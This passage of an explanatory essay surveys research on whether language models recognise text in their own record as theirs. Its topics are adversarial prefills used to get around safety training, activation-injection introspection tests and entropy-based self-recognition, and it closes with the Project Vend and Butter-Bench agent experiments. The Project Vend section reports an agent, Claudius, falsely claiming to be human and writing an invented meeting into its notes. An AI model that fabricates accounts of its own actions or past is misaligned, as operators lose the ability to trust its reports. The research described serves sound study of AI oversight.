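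Open models did no better on replies that researchers had inserted to get around safety training. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) tested ten models with up to 70 billion parameters and found none that reliably recognised such replies. On average, the models claimed to have intended them 25.3 percent of the time. Their answers also differed qualitatively depending on whether they were asked about their intention or about outside tampering.

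Wang and colleagues also recorded whether a model went back to its usual preference, which doesn't require asking it anything. If a model usually prefers indie games and still ends up choosing them after the inserted text favours blockbusters, it has resisted the insertion. Opus 4.5 often resisted without reporting that anything was wrong. After a false earlier reply, it did so in 28 percent of cases, and in only 4 percent it reported the insertion but went along with it.

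A model's preferences could explain this resistance more simply than recognition it can't put into words. A model that prefers indie games, for example, will drift back to them whoever wrote the previous line. In every model, resistance was much more common when the text went against the model's usual preference than when the text supported it. Rewriting inserted reasoning in another model's style made Anthropic's models much more likely to report it, but had little consistent effect on resistance.

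Models rarely mention inserted text unless someone asks. In a further test, Wang and colleagues gave 14 models the same conversations, with some of the assistant's turns replaced. When asked to assess the turns, Opus 4.6 ranked a random replaced turn as more suspicious than a random original one 80 percent of the time. When told only to continue, the models almost never objected. An agent at work is in the second situation, so its ability to detect false entries in its record may have little effect on what it does.

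### Noticing a disturbance

Lindsey also tested whether models can directly detect an added pattern. He told the model he might inject a thought, added a pattern such as the one for "bread", and asked whether it noticed anything. At the best strength and location, Opus 4.1 detected and named the pattern about 20 percent of the time before writing any related word. In 100 trials with no added pattern, none of the standard Claude models reported one. When he asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested it had noticed the pattern.

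*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also reports moderate detection with no false positives across a variety of prompts. It traces the ability to training that comes after a model has learned to predict text. Weakening the models' tendency to refuse requests improved detection by about 50 percent, which suggests that the models are better at detection than their performance on ordinary prompts shows.

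In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) replicated the experiment in large open models and concluded, more narrowly, that the models could detect an anomaly even when they couldn't reliably identify it. When they misidentified it, they often named a common, concrete thing. A model with this ability could detect that a word in its record was anomalous without being able to identify what it had been about to say.

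A more basic criticism is that the disturbance may leave a trace that is very easy to read. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave models nine numbered sentences, disturbed the activity for one of them and asked which it was. A fully pretrained model with 32 billion parameters answered correctly 89.6 percent of the time, and a probe on its activity was right 99.1 percent of the time. But the probe already scored 37.2 percent on the network before any training, compared with 11.1 percent for guessing. An untrained network can't introspect in any useful sense, so the information must spread through it simply because of how it is built.

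Rubin and colleagues don't show that the model uses the same trace as the probe or claim to have ruled out introspection. The model's score also fell to 37.7 percent when they disturbed a later layer. Still, their results make it risky to infer from one correct report that a model has general access to its own workings. Lindsey himself thinks several narrow mechanisms are the most prosaic explanation of his results. His "bread" test is the most relevant to authorship, but a model could pass it with a mechanism that only compares a word with earlier activity.

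### Recognising one's own writing

Researchers can also show a model a text from outside the conversation and ask whether the model wrote it. Early results conflicted. As Lindsey recounts, Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that language models had some ability to tell their own output from that of people and other models. That same year, Tim Davidson and colleagues used different prompts and found no consistent ability, because models picked whichever answer seemed best.

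*Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain the conflict. The researchers tested between 13 and 21 models in six formats and four kinds of task. Accuracy depended substantially on whether a model assessed one text or compared two, whether the text appeared in the user's or the assistant's role, and what the text was about. Models also tended to claim they had written the text they judged better. This is a serious problem for such tests, because a strong model will seem to recognise its own text when it is compared with a weak one.

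*LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) trains a classifier on a model's internal activity instead of relying on the model's answers. Using 8,192 news articles with human-written summaries, it found a strong signal that separated model-written summaries from human ones, even when the summaries were very short. This shows only that the network contains the information. Telling model-written text from human text is also easier than telling a model's own text from a similar model's.

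A model could recognize its own writing perfectly without remembering that it wrote it. *AwarenessBench* (2026) asks models to pick out their own continuation of a short text, and calls the task "amnesic authorship attribution" because a model has to rely on statistical regularities instead of recall. Style therefore wouldn't show which of two household robots wrote an entry in their shared log if both ran on copies of the same model.

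### A test that doesn't ask the model

Asvin G. and Lindsey found another sign of recognition in how certain a model is about its next token. They measured this with entropy,

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

where p_v is the probability of token v. The unit is the nat. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and complete certainty has an entropy of zero. While Llama-3.1-70B continued its own chat replies, its median entropy was 0.02 nats. On ordinary web text it was 1.74 nats, about the same as an even choice among six tokens.

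Chat replies and web pages differ in many ways, so the researchers also had five models answer the same 20 questions and gave every model all the answers. Each model was more certain when processing its own answers than any other model's, so the effect can't be explained by one model's text being easier to predict. The effect was essentially absent in models with about two billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion.

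Part of the explanation is that unsurprising input makes the model more certain about what comes next. Let S be the surprise of the latest token, H the entropy before it and ΔH the change in entropy after it. The researchers found approximately

$$\frac{\Delta H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H} + \beta$$

Because a is positive, a token more surprising than expected raises the entropy. In chats, β was strongly negative, so the entropy fell even when the token was exactly as surprising as expected. The researchers could also raise or lower the entropy by changing the internal activity that tracks surprise.

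The model doesn't seem to use this sensitivity when it answers a question about prefilling. Replacing only the part of the stored activity related to surprise and entropy left its verdict unchanged, while replacing the rest reversed it. A model's reports about its authorship can therefore diverge from its reactions to its own text, so testing one does not test the other.

In one 32-billion-parameter model, the effect appeared before any training that required the model to act and deal with the consequences. It was essentially absent after the model had learned to predict text, appeared in the assistant's role after training on example replies, and spread to other roles after training on preferences between replies. Later reinforcement learning strengthened it, so practice in acting may contribute. The effect also doesn't require the model to remember writing the text, since text from an identical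 copy would be equally unsurprising.

### A shopkeeper without a body

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, managed stock and prices. According to Willison's *Project Vend*, its tools included web search, a channel for talking to customers and a way to keep notes. People had to do any physical work.

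For a time, Claudius claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. It described a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. It also wrote that it had gone in person to the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family, to sign a contract, and that it would deliver products itself. When staff objected that it had no body, it sent messages to Anthropic's security team. It then recorded in its notes a fictitious meeting with that team, in which it learned that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke.

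The blazer is easy to explain from the model's training, since the people who write about running shops have bodies and clothes. The invented meeting is a more serious failure of memory. Once it was in the notes, Claudius could read them as evidence that the meeting had happened. A robot with a similar notes tool could write that it had put a key in the left drawer, then rely on that note and search there the next day. It could catch the mistake by checking the records of its actual commands, but only if it still had them.

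A second phase used newer models and, according to The Decoder, added an AI manager called Seymour Cash, after which discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half. The shop began to make money. That is evidence of better business decisions, but profit doesn't measure whether an agent's statements about its past are true. The model and the management both changed, so it is also hard to say what caused the improvement.

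### A language model in charge of a robot

Andon Labs also tested language models on a real robot. In *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), the models controlled a robot that had to find butter in an office and bring it to someone. Butter-Bench tests only the language model, not the controller, so the robot was a simple wheeled one that didn't need to grasp anything. The best model completed 40 percent of the tasks, while people averaged 95 percent.

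Six models took part, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer versions have replaced them, so their scores are a poor guide to current models' abilities, but their failures are still informative. Digitimes mentions robots that fell down stairs and models that failed to recognise that they had wheels. A language model's training data includes many descriptions of robots, but the model must identify which description fits the body it is controlling.

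One robot became famous for what it wrote when its battery was running low and it couldn't dock to recharge. eWeek's *When Robots Panic* (2025) describes how the text questioned life, expressed panic about death and turned into a musical. The robot's data can show whether such a text is right that the battery is low and docking has failed, but not whether the robot feels panic. The expressions of panic could have come entirely from fiction about doomed machines.

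The split between language model and controller also makes it harder for an agent to know what it has done. Suppose the language model writes "put the key in the left drawer", and the controller moves the arm and returns "done". The transcript now contains a command and a confirmation in the right roles, even if the key slipped out of the gripper on the way. The language model can correctly recognise the command as its own and still be wrong about what the robot did, unless it also gets a camera image showing the key on the floor.
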